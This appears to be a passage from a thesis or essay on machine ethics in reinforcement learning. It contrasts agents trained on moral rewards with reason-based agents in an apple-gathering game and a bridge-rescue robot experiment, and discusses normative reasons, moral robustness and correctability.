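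The assumption that fits the gathering game worst is that agents decide by their values and consider their own needs only to break ties. A hungry agent that kept its last apple would appear to care little about beneficence. Still, having people compare games seems a better way to set the bonus than guessing, since they can at least see what they are judging.

### Does the donor act for a reason?

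Philosophers call a fact that counts for or against an action a *normative reason*. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give the example of donating to Doctors Without Borders. A person who donates because people are dying acts for the right reason, unlike someone who makes the same donation to look good or because most doctors have brown eyes.

Their discussion, together with the case for reason-based agents in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, supplies the parts of an argument against moral rewards:

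1. A moral reason for an action is a fact about the situation that favours it, such as a neighbour's need.
2. An agent acts for a moral reason only if it acts because of such a fact.
3. An agent trained on moral rewards acts because an action has the highest expected reward.
4. The fact that an action has the highest expected reward is not a moral reason for it.

So the agent never acts for moral reasons, even if it always does the right thing. Knoks and Slavkovik make the related complaint that agents trained on human feedback can offer no better justification for their actions than "it maximized the reward".

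An agent with a surplus apple and a single decision to make might donate only because 0.7w exceeds 1. At a weight w of 1.5, it gains 0.05 by giving the apple away. At 1.4, it would lose 0.02, so it keeps the apple. The neighbour is just as hungry in both cases, so the neighbour's hunger is not what moves the agent to donate.

Premise 3 is nevertheless open to doubt. Rewards shape a policy during training, but the finished policy can run without them. In the larger gathering games, the policy is a neural network that turns the agent's observations into action probabilities. The agent donates at a given moment because it has more than k apples and the box has room. Similarly, children learn to share partly because adults praise them, but people don't conclude that every gift they make afterwards is for the sake of praise.

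This objection shows that an agent trained on rewards could respond to moral reasons, but it gives little support for the claim that the donor in the gathering game does so. The reason for giving is the neighbour's need. The donor responds to its own surplus and the space in the box, and it cannot see how many apples its neighbour has.

Knoks and Slavkovik don't go as far as the argument does. They are willing to call behaviour moral if it follows the best policy under a separate moral reward function, but they reject reward functions that mix moral and non-moral rewards. In one of their examples, researchers used rewards learned from demonstrations to teach a Pac-Man agent to spare the ghosts. Those rewards combined game points with the intended moral penalties, which left no purely moral standard to judge the agent by. Ethical embedding seems to pass this test, because the designer keeps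 Rₑ separate even though the agent receives only a sum.

Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that reasons come in different kinds and are more than numbers to add up. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child has done the right thing but still owes the friend an apology, because the promise still counts. If the two reasons are added as numbers, the total doesn't show the promise separately. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a newer system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. But that ranking is fixed, while the relative importance of two considerations can change with the situation.

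The thesis on reason-based agents also overstates its case when it objects that moral rewards commit a designer to consequentialism. The gathering game penalises an agent for trying to take an apple it doesn't need, even when the box is empty and the attempt has no result. The thesis is more convincing when it points out that moral conflicts are resolved by comparing reward totals, without anyone deciding how to resolve them. Whether an agent should push one person off a bridge to save another then depends on which total is larger.

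### Giving an agent reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an architecture in which the agent works with reasons directly. In its example, a robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It could knock a person on the bridge into the water, or a person may already be drowning. The robot's rules are to wait if somebody is on the bridge and to rescue anybody who is drowning, and the second rule has priority.

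At each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts, such as "a person is drowning".
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger.
3. If no available action fits all of those rules, it drops the one with lower priority.
4. It blocks every action that does not fit the rules that remain.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses among the remaining actions. This resembles the norm-based supervisors described earlier, but the robot learns its rules through correction. A *moral judge*, who could be a person, tells it what it should have done and why, and the program adds a rule or changes the priorities.

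Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that really apply favour it overall. A badly taught robot could act in a way that is internally but not externally justified, so this architecture shares the limit that the ethical embedding researchers acknowledge.

The thesis built such a robot and compared it with one trained by ethical embedding. The embedding algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 when the robot had to behave ethically from any state. The hardest case was a robot about to deliver its parcel that had to turn back for a rescue. The thesis trained the robot at 3.45, slightly below the computed weight. These are the results over 1,000 test episodes for each robot:

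| | Reason-based | Ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| **Parcels delivered** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Episodes in which somebody needed rescue** | 631 | 874 |
| **Episodes with a successful rescue** | 631 | 874 |
| **People pushed off the bridge** | 44 | 0 |

All 44 pushes happened when the two duties conflicted. The reason-based robot rushed to the rescue, as its priorities required. The other robot had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

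Both robots rescued somebody in every episode that required it, so the difference in rescues means less than it appears to. The robot trained by embedding had learned where a person would fall in and waited there. The reason-based robot continued its delivery, which often ended the episode before anyone fell. Waiting at the right spot would be admirable foresight in a real emergency, but in the simulation it also prolonged the episode until the robot could earn a reward for a rescue.

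### When circumstances change

A designer may reasonably say that reliable conduct is all that matters. A donated apple brings a neighbour closer to its threshold whatever led the donor to give it, and the robot that maximised its reward knocked nobody into the water. Knoks and Slavkovik have some sympathy with this starting point. They adopt a definition of a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil, and they think people have an interest in making the effects of such agents beneficial.

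But an agent that behaves reliably in one environment may not do so in another. The thesis calls an agent *morally robust* if its behaviour changes in morally significant ways only when the circumstances do, and in proportion to that change. A robot that has learned to wait where people usually fall in could be in the wrong place if they began falling in somewhere else.

Using reasons also causes problems. In a version with chance events, the reason-based robot started every test with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge. If the robot collided with the second person, there was a 50% chance that person would fall into the water. When a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the robot succeeded in 761 of 1,000 rescues and knocked 456 people into the water. When that chance was 30%, it succeeded in only 413 and knocked in 450. Its priorities stayed the same even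 though rushing achieved much less. The thesis defends this by arguing that the judge who taught the robot did not know the probabilities, but concedes that the results may make people resent the rule.

For the gathering game, one can work out where the two designs would part ways. Suppose one agent has learned its best policy under the published ethical reward and a weight of 2.6, so that a gift brings 1.82 and costs 1. The other can see who is in need, and follows the rule that an agent with a surplus must help a needy neighbour get an apple. (No experiment has made this comparison.) The designer then changes the game without changing the rewards or the rule:

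| Situation | Agent trained on the reward | Agent with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is in need and the box has room** | Donates | May keep its apples |
| **The box destroys every apple put into it** | Donates, gaining 0.82 each time | Has no reason to use the box |
| **The box is full, but agents can hand apples over directly** | Keeps its apples, as handing one over earns no bonus | Hands one to a needy neighbour |
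| **Giving up an apple costs 2** | Keeps its apples, as 2 is more than 1.82 | Gives to a needy neighbour |

The rule does better in the first three situations mainly because it refers to need and the reward does not. A reward for getting neighbours out of need would handle those situations too, if the designer could measure need. The choice between rewards and reasons matters only in the last situation, because a large enough loss outweighs any fixed bonus. Even there, a lexicographic learner that put ethics first would keep giving. The rule also depends on what the agent can detect, so an agent following it would keep donating too if it did not know that the box destroyed apples.

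The stronger practical case for reasons is that they make an agent's behaviour easier to explain and correct. An agent with the rule can cite its neighbour's need when somebody asks why it gave an apple away. If it overlooks that need, a judge can point it out, and the agent gains a new rule that applies wherever the same fact recurs. To correct agents trained on a reward, the designer has to change a number, compute a new weight and train them again.

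The reason-based design still uses rewards. The robot infers from its rules that it must rescue someone, but it learns how to do so from a hand-written reward for getting everyone out of the water quickly. The judge in the experiments, a program with hand-written rules, expected the robot to go first to whoever had fallen in first. The robot went to whoever was nearest, and the judge marked it as wrong even though both applied the same duty to rescue.
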